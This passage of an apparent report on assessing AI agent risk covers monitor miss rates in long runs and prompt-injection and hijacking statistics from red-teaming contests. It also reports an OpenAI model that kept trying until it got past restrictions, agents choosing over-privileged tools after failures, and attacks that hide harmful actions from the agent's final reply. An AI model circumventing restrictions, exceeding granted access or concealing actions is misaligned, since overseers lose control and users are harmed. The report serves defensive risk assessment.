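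The averages also hide extreme cases. The cluster for deploying fixes to live web applications has a moderate average risk score of 3.6, but it may include a few deployments that could do enormous damage. And Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous task that only one company gives its agents would not show up. Rare tasks like these matter most for catastrophic risk.

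### Do automated monitors miss more in long runs?

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested automated monitors on runs in which a coding agent departs from its task, for example by sending private data to an outside address or deleting a database. Language models wrote the runs, using 127 patterns from real incidents and security databases. Each harmful run has a label marking the step where it turns harmful.

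The main measure concerns timing. Let $s_r$ be the first harmful step and $s_d$ the step at which the monitor raises its first alert. Among the harmful runs in which the monitor raises any alert, the early intervention rate is the share with

$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3.$$

An alert before $s_r$ does not count, because it is a false alarm about harmless work. The table gives the rate by length for a language model that judges each step before the agent carries it out, and for a filter that searches the text for 847 suspicious patterns. The last row is a calculation, explained below.

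| | 3–8 steps | 9–14 steps | 15–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Pattern filter | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Random alert after the harmful turn | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The judge's rate falls by a third between the shortest and longest runs, but some of this is built into the measure. In a run of five steps, any alert after the agent turns harmful comes within three steps, because the run ends. The last row shows how often an alert would count as early if it came at a random step between the harmful turn and the end of the run, given the range of lengths and turning points in the data. That figure falls even more steeply, although a random alert is no less informed in a long run than in a short one. (The judge scores below the random alert because some of its alerts come before the turn, which cannot happen in the last row.)

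Long runs also contain more harmless steps before the turn, and each could trigger a false alarm. Felicia and colleagues record only the monitor's first alert, so if that is a false alarm, they don't record a later correct one.

The early intervention rate covers only the harmful runs in which the monitor raised an alert, so subtracting it from one does not give the miss rate. Multiplying it by the share of harmful runs that trigger any alert gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor catches in time. For the judge on this set of runs, that is about $0.59 \times 0.62 = 0.37$. On a separate set of 216 runs, half of them harmful, which Felicia and colleagues built from incident patterns they had not used before, it is $0.89 \times 0.95 = 0.85$. Changing the test set made more difference than changing the length. The longest runs in either set have 20 steps, and the deployment agent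 might take that many in its first few minutes.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used longer runs and tested whether diagnostic systems could find the critical error in a run that had already failed. The critical error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have allowed the task to succeed, and only the exact step counted as correct. Existing methods scored 35–50% on short runs and less than 15% on long ones, while the paper's new method stayed above 20%.

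Here too the measure gets harder with length, because a longer run offers more wrong answers. Runs average about nine steps in the dataset with the shortest runs and 120 in the dataset with the longest. A random guess would therefore be right roughly one time in nine on the shortest runs and one time in 120 on the longest. The new method's score fell from 48% on the shortest runs to 24% on the longest, but the lower score was a much larger multiple of what guessing would achieve.

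Long runs also contain more mistakes to sort through. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Only 50 of the errors were critical, and the agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. People also found long runs harder to judge. Three annotators agreed less about the critical step in coding runs averaging 120 steps (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) than in customer-service runs averaging 29 (0.91). The difference in subject may explain some of the gap.

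Finding the exact cause of a known failure is much harder than noticing that something is wrong, so an accuracy below 15% does not imply a miss rate above 85%. Low accuracy matters more after an alert. If a monitor stops the deployment agent on the ninth day, an engineer has to work out from a very long log what went wrong and whether it is safe to continue.

### Longer runs, longer harms

A monitor that reads every step equally well can still miss a larger share of harmful steps in a longer run, because keeping the number of false alarms fixed requires a higher alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each step a suspicion score. The scores of harmless steps follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful steps follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. If a company tolerates an average of one false alarm per run, then in a run of 100 steps it can set the threshold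 so that 1% of harmless steps exceed it, and the monitor misses 25% of harmful steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, only 0.01% of harmless steps can exceed the threshold, and the monitor misses 76% of harmful steps.

The company could accept more false alarms. At one a day over the two weeks, the monitor would miss about half of the harmful steps. Either way, task length affects the miss rate because someone has to decide how many interruptions people will put up with, and a test on short runs doesn't show that decision.

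A long run makes a single harmful step harder to catch, but a longer harmful project gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If a harmful project takes ten steps and the monitor's misses are independent, even a monitor that misses 76% of harmful steps will miss all ten only 7% of the time. Assuming independence favors the monitor, since one monitor is likely to have the same blind spot at each step. The number of steps in a task doesn't distinguish a long run with one harmful step from a long harmful project.

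This may be one reason why the evidence on length is mixed. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two became much less accurate as sessions got longer, while the other five stayed level or improved. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several members from the AI company OpenAI, found that monitors generally detected hidden side tasks more easily when the agent's run or its written reasoning was longer.

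More text helps a monitor only if it contains the evidence the monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that access to an agent's written reasoning often improves monitoring substantially, but that the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the agent.

A monitor's performance also depends on how it handles the earlier part of a run. The judge in *StepShield* had an early intervention rate of 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the previous five steps, and 0.55 when it saw the entire history. Qi and colleagues let their system consult summaries of distant steps and full records of recent ones. When they cut the history short instead, accuracy fell from 53% to 20% on the customer-service runs and from 24% to 15% on the coding runs. Some of the decline with length is therefore an engineering problem that better engineering may reduce.

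### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods, which the company made available to some of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation it got past a restriction after running for about an hour. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no failure. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

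Persistence affects two of the numbers in the deployment example together. It raises the probability of a harmful attempt, the 0.02, and it also means that the agent may make several attempts. If the monitor blocks each one with a probability of 90%, independently, then the chance that at least one of five gets past it is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

The miss rate rises from 0.1 per attempt to 0.41 per run. But if the first alert stops the run, there are no later attempts and the miss rate per run stays at 0.1. A monitor that only blocks actions is therefore much weaker against a persistent agent than one that can stop the run, even if the two perform identically in a test with one attempt per run.

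Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that each action in a sequence could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The same problem occurs in accounting. If payments above $1,000 need a signature, an employee can make ten payments of $900 without breaking the rule. A reviewer who sees the payments one by one could judge each correctly and still miss the pattern.

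After the incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It had found that the model retained its instructions less well in long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. A new monitor follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

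OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This is good evidence that long runs can reveal failures that shorter tests do not, but weaker evidence about how well the repair works. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so an assessor cannot derive a miss rate. The replays tested failures that the company already knew about. OpenAI also changed the model and the monitoring together, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed. Any count of observed circumventions depends on how well the same safeguards detect them. The human check is also limited, because a user who relies on the monitor for alerts may never look at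 a run it did not flag.

### Can the factors be separated?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. If they are right, a correlation between wide access, long tasks and weak supervision only describes how companies currently deploy agents, and companies could change that.

Some of Anthropic's figures support this. The median Claude Code turn runs for about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined autonomy. Anthropic concludes that users grant its models less autonomy than the models could handle, and that autonomy depends on the product and its users as well as the model.

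Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also treat access and autonomy as separate choices, but they think the two are linked in practice. The more autonomously an agent works, the less opportunity people have to correct its mistakes, so a careful designer gives it less access. For example, an agent that scans new legislation continuously might have read-only access to outside sources. If every company did this, wide access would tend to go with low autonomy, which is the opposite of the correlation that worries risk assessors. Multiplying the average risk multipliers for access and autonomy across a portfolio would then overstate its risk. Safin and Balta support their view with argument and two worked examples from the public sector, but they didn't survey actual deployments. It is an open question whether careful designers outnumber hurried ones.

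A long horizon is harder to separate from weak supervision. Suppose the deployment agent takes 10,000 steps in its two weeks and an engineer spends 20 seconds approving each. The approvals would take about 56 hours, most of the engineer's working time, and few people would still be reading carefully on the second day. Long tasks therefore discourage people from approving each step, whatever the designer intends. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring such approval, arguing that it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

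However, the designer can choose a different kind of supervision. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints, which are fixed pauses at steps chosen in advance. If 100 of the agent's 10,000 steps are consequential, an engineer could spend five minutes on each and finish in a little over eight hours. Safin and Balta also recommend escalation, in which the agent pauses when it is unsure. Escalation suits an agent whose reliability varies, but unlike a checkpoint, it depends on the agent's own judgement.

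Checkpoints require someone to know beforehand which steps are consequential. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is the difficult part, because harm may come from a series of steps that each look minor. A reviewer would need to see at least both the change and the steps that led to it.

The company could also divide the two weeks into ten one-day tasks, with a review between them. Each task would then be closer to the lengths at which people have tested monitors. This helps only if the reviews cover the work so far. If each day's monitor starts afresh and the agent keeps its notes and credentials, a harmful sequence can span several tasks.

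All this counts against using an average correlation to correct the estimate for a particular task. Claude found no human involvement in 27% of all the API calls that Anthropic sampled and in 33% of those on highly complex tasks, so an assessor who knows only that a task is complex should lean towards the higher figure. An assessor who has seen how the company supervises the agent should use that evidence instead. A company can decide how long a task runs and who approves what, but it has to measure how its monitor's miss rate changes with task length, using runs about as long as the real ones and the alarm threshold it will actually use.

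## How does wider access change the effect of the other factors?

A company also decides what its agent can reach. A weighted sum of the agent's tools and permissions is a better way to rate that access than a simple count, and security researchers made the same change when they faced a similar problem with ordinary software. But a weighted sum still misses harms that need several kinds of access at once.

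### Attack surface

A system's attack surface is everything in it that an attacker could use to get in and do damage. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) divides it into three parts. Entry and exit points are the pieces of code that take in data from outside or send it out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored files or records that an attacker can also reach, so the attacker can write something that the system reads later. For an agent, a web search tool is an entry point, an email tool is both an entry and an exit point, and the agent's notes are stored data that an attacker may find a way to write to.

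Each item counts in proportion to the damage $d$ an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort $e$ of gaining the access rights to use it. With $M$ for the entry and exit points, $C$ for the channels and $I$ for the untrusted data items, the measure is three sums:

$$\left(\sum_{m \in M} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\ \ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\ \ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d_i}{e_i}\right).$$

Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count misleading because code that runs with full administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than code that doesn't. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) uses the sums only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same operating system. An assessor could compare two set-ups of the deployment agent this way, but the result would not be a probability.

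Adding the factors can also understate how much removing one of them reduces risk. If the company closed every route by which its agent can send data out, the sums would fall somewhat, but the chance of an outsider stealing data through the agent would fall to zero.

### An outsider's route and the agent's own

Attack surface concerns attacks by outsiders. They usually use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. The agent's language model receives the user's instructions and the outside text together and can't reliably tell them apart. If the agent follows the outsider's instructions and does something harmful, the outsider has hijacked it.

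An agent can also misuse its access with no outsider involved, by mistake or because it is pursuing something its user does not want. Access limits help whether or not an outsider is involved. *PRISM* (2026), a method for trimming an agent's tools, reduces what a hijacked agent can reach, although it does not prevent prompt injection. Removing a tool also keeps the agent from misusing it without an outsider's influence. OpenAI advises companies that use agents to have access controls that still work when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned".

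Agents often use more access than they need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) tested cases where a standard tool and a more powerful one can both do the job, but the standard tool temporarily fails. The untrained model made an over-privileged choice in 45.2% of cases, and prompting it to mind its privileges lowered this only to 41.2%. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports from earlier work that such choices are common across eleven models and become more frequent after failures. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced over-privileged choices in every model that made them at a measurable rate.

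Switching to a more powerful tool after an error message is far less serious than sabotage, but longer tasks give an AI more occasions to do it, because two weeks of work contain many more failed tool calls than an hour does. An AI that would probably leave a spare administrator tool unused in a short task may well use it in a long one.

### Harms that need a combination

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An outsider can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft is impossible. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the problem, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and notes that the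 vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which the data could be sent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turns this into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

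An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. Because the last property includes changing things, the rule covers outsiders who want to break a server as well as those who want to steal from it.

Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could instruct to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real inbox, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. This last version has the same tools as the vulnerable one, so counting tools would make the two look equally risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a designer can limit access. A tool count reflects only the first, which is the set of tools the agent sees. The other four are whether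 the current step needs a particular call, what the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a helper agent.

If each of Meta's three properties scores 1 when the agent has it and 0 when it doesn't, the outsider's pathway exists only when the product of the scores is 1. Adding the scores instead gives 2 for an agent that lacks one property and 3 for an agent that has all three, so the total rises by only half even though the pathway goes from absent to present.

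The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools form 10 pairs and 10 triples, while twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Most of these are harmless because they lack one of the ingredients. Suppose that two of the twenty tools bring in outside content, three reach private data, one can send data out, and the other fourteen do none of these things. Then only

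$$2 \times 3 \times 1 = 6$$

of the 1,140 triples are dangerous. Adding a calculator creates 190 new triples, none of them dangerous. Adding a second tool that can send data out doubles the dangerous triples to 12, and removing both senders leaves none. (Going from 6 to 12 does not double the risk, since an attacker needs only one.)

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looked for these ingredients in real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found 121 servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data, and 89 with one that has network access. Most servers offered only one kind of capability, but users combine servers, and a single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a GitHub tool that could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

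An agent that turns against its user needs less access than an outside attacker does, because it doesn't have to receive an instruction. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) considers a malicious or compromised agent that reads a sensitive file and sends it away with another tool. Blocking access to either the file or the sending tool prevents this, but the Rule of Two allows an agent to have both. One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that can change live company systems, satisfies the rule because it reads nothing untrustworthy. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

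The deployment agent is similar. If it reads software packages and documentation from the internet, it has all three properties. If it were given vetted copies of both instead, it would comply with the rule but still hold the credentials for the live servers.

### How often does hijacking succeed?

There is little evidence on how the number of connections affects attack success. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) tested agents connected to one to five MCP servers, with an attacker controlling one of them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, 72.4% of attacks also spread to the operations of other servers. These figures come from a single preprint, and the exact rates may not apply to other systems.

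The preprint's rates also apply only once a server is compromised, and using more servers makes that more likely. If each server independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, there would be about a 4.9% chance of at least one compromise among five servers. Combined with the preprint's rates, the risk would rise from $0.01 \times 0.478 \approx 0.5\%$ with one server to roughly $0.049 \times 0.783 \approx 3.8\%$ with five, about eight times as high.

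There is much more data on the kind of access. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules. Attacks aimed at a prohibited action had an average success rate of 4.2% when the attacker addressed the agent directly and 36.8% when the instructions came through third-party content. Reading outside content therefore exposes an agent to a much more effective kind of attack.

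A later contest concentrated on this kind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to trigger a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of what had happened. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the others in between. As CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses, every model failed at least once. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took part in the analysis.)

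Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that called specialised tools, for example in finance or healthcare, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The tasks differed as well as the access, so these differences can't be attributed to access alone. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. The attackers could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so the rates are best read as upper bounds for a single exchange with models of that generation.

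Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. But the chance of success varied between scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and every attempt at the other 24 failed.

CAISI's earlier *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, directly measured the effect of repeated attacks on an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. In simulated office work, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and attacks designed for this model reached 81%. CAISI then took five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

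About one attack in five failed all 25 times, because some tasks were much easier to trigger than others. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ with an average $p$ therefore overstates the effect of repetition, as it did for the clustered bad steps in long runs. The single-attempt rate still understates the risk from an attacker who can easily try again.

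### Longer tasks and more channels

An agent that reads outside content meets more of it in a longer task. Suppose the deployment agent reads 2,000 outside pages in its two weeks, one page in 1,000 contains an attack aimed at agents like it, and each attack works with a probability of 0.5%. The chance of a hijacking is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.005)^{2000} \approx 1\%.$$

With a model that gives in 8.5% of the time, it is about 16%. Doubling the length of the task nearly doubles these figures as long as they are small. If the agent reads only vetted material, there is nothing to double, and a longer task adds no risk by this route. So an assessor can't choose a multiplier for task horizon without knowing what the agent reads. (The calculation assumes independent attacks, so it probably overstates the risk for long tasks.)

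Length also affects whether a task complies with the Rule of Two. The rule applies to a whole session, which lasts until the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. An agent that reads a web page on the first day of a session, opens a private database on the fifth and sends a report on the ninth has combined all three properties, even if it never had more than one in use at a time. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then read internal data, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it switches. Starting a new session also helps, but less if the agent saves outside text in its notes and rereads them. Those notes are untrusted data in Manadhata and colleagues' sense.

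Wider access also makes monitoring harder. Partnership on AI expects agents with broad affordances to fail in subtler or cascading ways, and recommends checks at several points in the work. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on scientific supercomputers, describes a leak in which one agent writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends text to an approved outside service. Each action looks ordinary, and account permissions don't flag the read if the user is entitled to see the data.

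The number of channels to watch can exceed the number of tools. Willison points out that data can leave in a web request, in the address of an image or in a link that the user clicks. Suppose a company monitors four channels with a miss rate of 0.05 each and has overlooked a fifth. An attacker who finds the fifth will get through every time, even though the average miss rate over the five is 0.24.

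The 2026 contest gives some idea of how often a person who reads only an agent's final reply would miss a harmful action. When the agent took the harmful action, its reply also met the contest's criteria, which always included concealment, in about 53% of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The attackers were aiming for concealment, so ordinary accidents may be easier to see. The full record of tool calls would show more, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

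### Narrower access, fewer approvals

Restrictions on access can also reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows this with information-flow control, which restricts how data may move between an agent's tools. Each piece of data is labeled with whether it is trusted and who may read it, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Once the agent reads a stranger's email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and it needs a person's approval for consequential actions. It may still send data without approval to people already allowed to read it. Ordinary program code enforces these rules, so no wording in the email can change them.

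Kolluri and colleagues first had an agent ask for approval of every consequential action, as many products do. They then added the labels, so that the agent asked only about actions that would break a rule. They also built an agent called Prudentia that takes the rules into account when it plans. It can pass an untrusted email from one tool to another without reading it, or ask the user to vouch for the email once. If the email lists ten jobs, vouching for it takes the user one decision instead of ten.

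The table shows results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CAISI also used. Each approval count is the total over all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Approvals | Completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | asks about every consequential action | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini | labels added | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
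| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | asks about every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | labels added | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, the labels alone removed a third of the approvals with no fewer tasks completed. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asked, and it completed more tasks. In a separate test on simulated websites, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals because it could post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text.

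The gains depend on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 61.4% of the office tasks, compared with 72.2% for the agent that always asked. It also cost four to ten times as much to run as the same model with labels alone, although Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost. The security guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that a person rejects every hijacked action that comes up for approval. The second assumption is more plausible if that person sees seven requests rather than fifty.

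A rating scheme with a fixed multiplier for autonomy would score Prudentia as riskier than the agent that always asks, because Prudentia does more without a person. For hijacking, this ranking is backwards, or at least unsupported, since the rules block the actions that the approvals were meant to catch. The ranking may be right for misuse by the agent itself. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planning model is trustworthy, and their rules allow any action it chooses based on trusted data. If the deployment agent decided by itself to build a backdoor into the servers, the labels would not stop it, but one of the approvals they had made unnecessary might have. A company worried about both hijacking and misuse by the agent should therefore keep requiring a person's approval for changes to the live servers, even where the information-flow rules would allow them.

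## How can interaction terms be added to a factor rating?

A fixed multiplier for autonomy changes the risk rating by the same proportion whether or not the agent operates under strict data rules. Statisticians handle this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one factor depend on the level of another. Choosing a value for the term is much harder than adding it to a risk formula. Whether the factors interact at all also depends on the scale the assessor uses to measure risk.

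### From a product to a sum

Suppose a short task with narrow access has a risk of 0.00001, and that a long horizon and broad access each multiply the risk by 10. Let $H$ be 1 for a long task and 0 for a short one, and let $B$ be 1 for broad access and 0 for narrow. Then

$$\log_{10} p = -5 + H + B.$$

Multiplying factor scores is the same as adding their logarithms. This is a log-linear model with main effects only, in which each factor shifts the logarithm of the risk by a fixed amount, whatever the level of the other factor. A long task with broad access gets a base-10 logarithm of $-3$, or a risk of 0.001.

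The interaction term is a multiple of the product $HB$:

$$\log_{10} p = -5 + H + B + c\,HB.$$

$HB$ is 1 only when the task is long and the access is broad, so the new term changes the risk for that combination and not for the other three. It multiplies the risk by $10^c$, the interaction factor. A factor of 5 raises a risk of 0.001 to 0.005, and a factor of 0.2 lowers it to 0.0002.

The interaction factor could be above or below 1. A long task gives an agent time to combine kinds of access that would be harmless separately, which would push the factor above 1. But if both ratings partly reflect the same fact, such as the agent's ability to keep notes between sessions, a factor below 1 corrects for the double counting. A real interaction of 5 and an overlap correction of 0.2 would multiply to 1, so a measured factor of 1 doesn't show that both are absent. Better definitions of the ratings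 can remove the overlap, but not the real interaction.

### Interaction on which scale?

In the example, each factor alone raises the risk from 0.00001 to 0.0001, an increase of 0.00009. If the two increases simply added up, a task with both would have a risk of

$$0.00001 + 0.00009 + 0.00009 = 0.00019.$$

This is almost the same as the 0.0002 that came from an interaction factor of 0.2. So a joint risk of 0.0002 means a strong negative interaction under multiplication but practically none under addition. A joint risk of 0.001 means no interaction under multiplication and a large positive one under addition.

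A third option is the odds scale, which gives noticeably different results from multiplying risks only when the risks are large. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in ordinary conditions, 30% when runs are long, and 30% when the agent's code is in an unfamiliar language. For a long run in an unfamiliar language, adding the increases predicts a miss rate of 50%, multiplying by the risk ratios predicts 90%, and multiplying the odds by the odds ratios predicts about 62%. If the measured rate is 62%, the interaction is positive on the additive scale, negative on the multiplicative scale and absent on the odds scale.

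Knowing how two factors cause harm can help an assessor decide whether to add or multiply their effects. The effects roughly add if the factors open separate routes to harm. For example, a long run may lead an agent to forget an instruction, while a connection to strangers' email may let an outsider hijack it. The effects tend to multiply if both factors act on the same route. For example, doubling both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds produces four times as many successes on average.

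For a decision about safeguards, the difference in absolute risk matters most. If a long task with broad access has a joint risk of 0.001, shortening it removes 0.0009 of risk, but shortening a long task with narrow access removes only 0.00009. A company that can break up only one of its long tasks should choose the one with broad access, even though the log-linear model has no interaction term.

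### How AI scoring schemes combine their factors

Several published schemes for scoring AI agents or systems make quite different assumptions about how factors combine. *Recursive Governance*, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* and *AURA* all rate agents from a list of features. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a scoring system, now at version 0.8, for software flaws in agents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader method for AI systems that borrows from nuclear and aerospace engineering.

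| Scheme | Rule for combining | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Governance* | $0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$ | Impact $I$ and autonomy $A$ interact; the tool score $T$ interacts with neither |
| *ARC* | Highest of twelve scores | Only the worst feature matters |
| *AURA* | Weighted average of all scores | No interactions on the scale of the scores |
| OWASP | $[C + (10 - C)f] \times m$ | The flaw $C$ and the agent's features $f$ combine like independent causes |
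| Wisakanto and colleagues | $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)\,P(Z \mid X, Y)$ for each scenario, then the highest risk level | Conditional probabilities carry the dependence |

The first scheme multiplies impact, rated from 1 to 10, by autonomy, rated from 1 to 5. Moving from the lowest autonomy to the highest therefore adds 24 points for an agent with an impact of 10, but only 4.8 for one with an impact of 2. This is sensible because autonomy matters more where mistakes do more harm. The tool score is the sum of a weight for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, with a cap of 20. The formula leaves out the interaction between access and approval, so a wire-transfer tool adds 2 points whether a person approves every transfer or none, unless the agent has already reached the cap.

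*Recursive Governance* presents the cap as proof that a large number of tools can never by itself lift an agent into a higher risk tier. This is true only for agents well below the boundary. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9, which is in the lowest tier. Forty tools that only read internal data bring it to 17, above the cut-off of 15.2 for the next tier. (The scheme handles dependence between agents separately, adding 15 points for each failed agent whose output this one relies on and 5 for each blocked one.)

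*ARC* scores twelve features from 1 to 3. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, as does full autonomy. A single 2 is enough for the medium tier, and the tier is low if every score is 1. The scheme also averages the scores, but the average can't change the tier, so apart from the autonomy rule, the highest score decides it. This works well when features overlap, because counting the same fact twice doesn't raise the maximum. But it also ignores combinations. An agent with a 2 for sensitive data, a 2 for reach into other systems and a 2 for ways to send data out gets the same tier as an agent with only one of those 2s.

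A weighted average can hide a high-risk feature or a high-risk pair of features. If *AURA* is applied with ten equally weighted features, two with the maximum score and eight with zero, the total is 20 out of 100. Under its sample thresholds, an agent may carry out any action that scores below 30 without asking. *AURA* also measures how unevenly the scores are distributed, which would give 80 out of 100 here, and it recommends a targeted review when this measure is high and the average is low. The second measure shows that the risk is concentrated, but it can't detect an interaction because it would be the same whichever two features had the high scores. *AURA* also includes a heat-map of correlated scores, which helps people choose safeguards but doesn't affect the total.

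OWASP's formula starts with the severity $C$ of a software flaw on the standard scale from 0 to 10. It then rates ten features of the agent, including autonomy, tools and persistent memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average of these, times a multiplier for how far attackers have developed an exploit, is $f$. The last term, $m$, is 1 with weak safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones. One of OWASP's examples is a flaw with a severity of 7.1 that lets an attacker's message spread errors through a chain of agents. The ten features add up to 8 and the exploit multiplier is 0.97, so $f$ is 0.776 and the score is

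$$7.1 + (10 - 7.1) \times 0.776 \approx 9.4.$$

OWASP calls the agent's features a "force multiplier" for the flaw, but the formula doesn't multiply one by the other in that sense. Leaving safeguards aside, it is equivalent to

$$10 - \text{score} = (10 - C)(1 - f).$$

If the scores are divided by ten and treated as probabilities, this formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. Raising one feature's rating from 0 to 1 adds 0.78 points to the score of a flaw with a severity of 2, but only 0.10 to that of a flaw with a severity of 9. The agent's features therefore raise the score least for the most severe flaws. An effect like this is hard to avoid on a scale that stops at 10.

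OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Interactions are hard to define on such a scale, because stretching part of it could create or remove one. Strong safeguards cut every score by a third, whatever features the agent has, which would bring the 9.4 down to 6.3, from critical to medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and based on consensus. An assessor has to avoid counting a human approval step twice, since it could lower both the autonomy rating and $m$.

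Wisakanto and colleagues come closest to handling dependence properly. In their method, assessors break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. They place the result in a likelihood band and the harm in one of six severity bands, and a table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. In the more thorough versions of the method, assessors also go through pairs of features and write a new scenario wherever a pair creates or amplifies a risk. An assessor who thinks long tasks and broad access are especially dangerous together would therefore estimate that combination directly, without an interaction factor.

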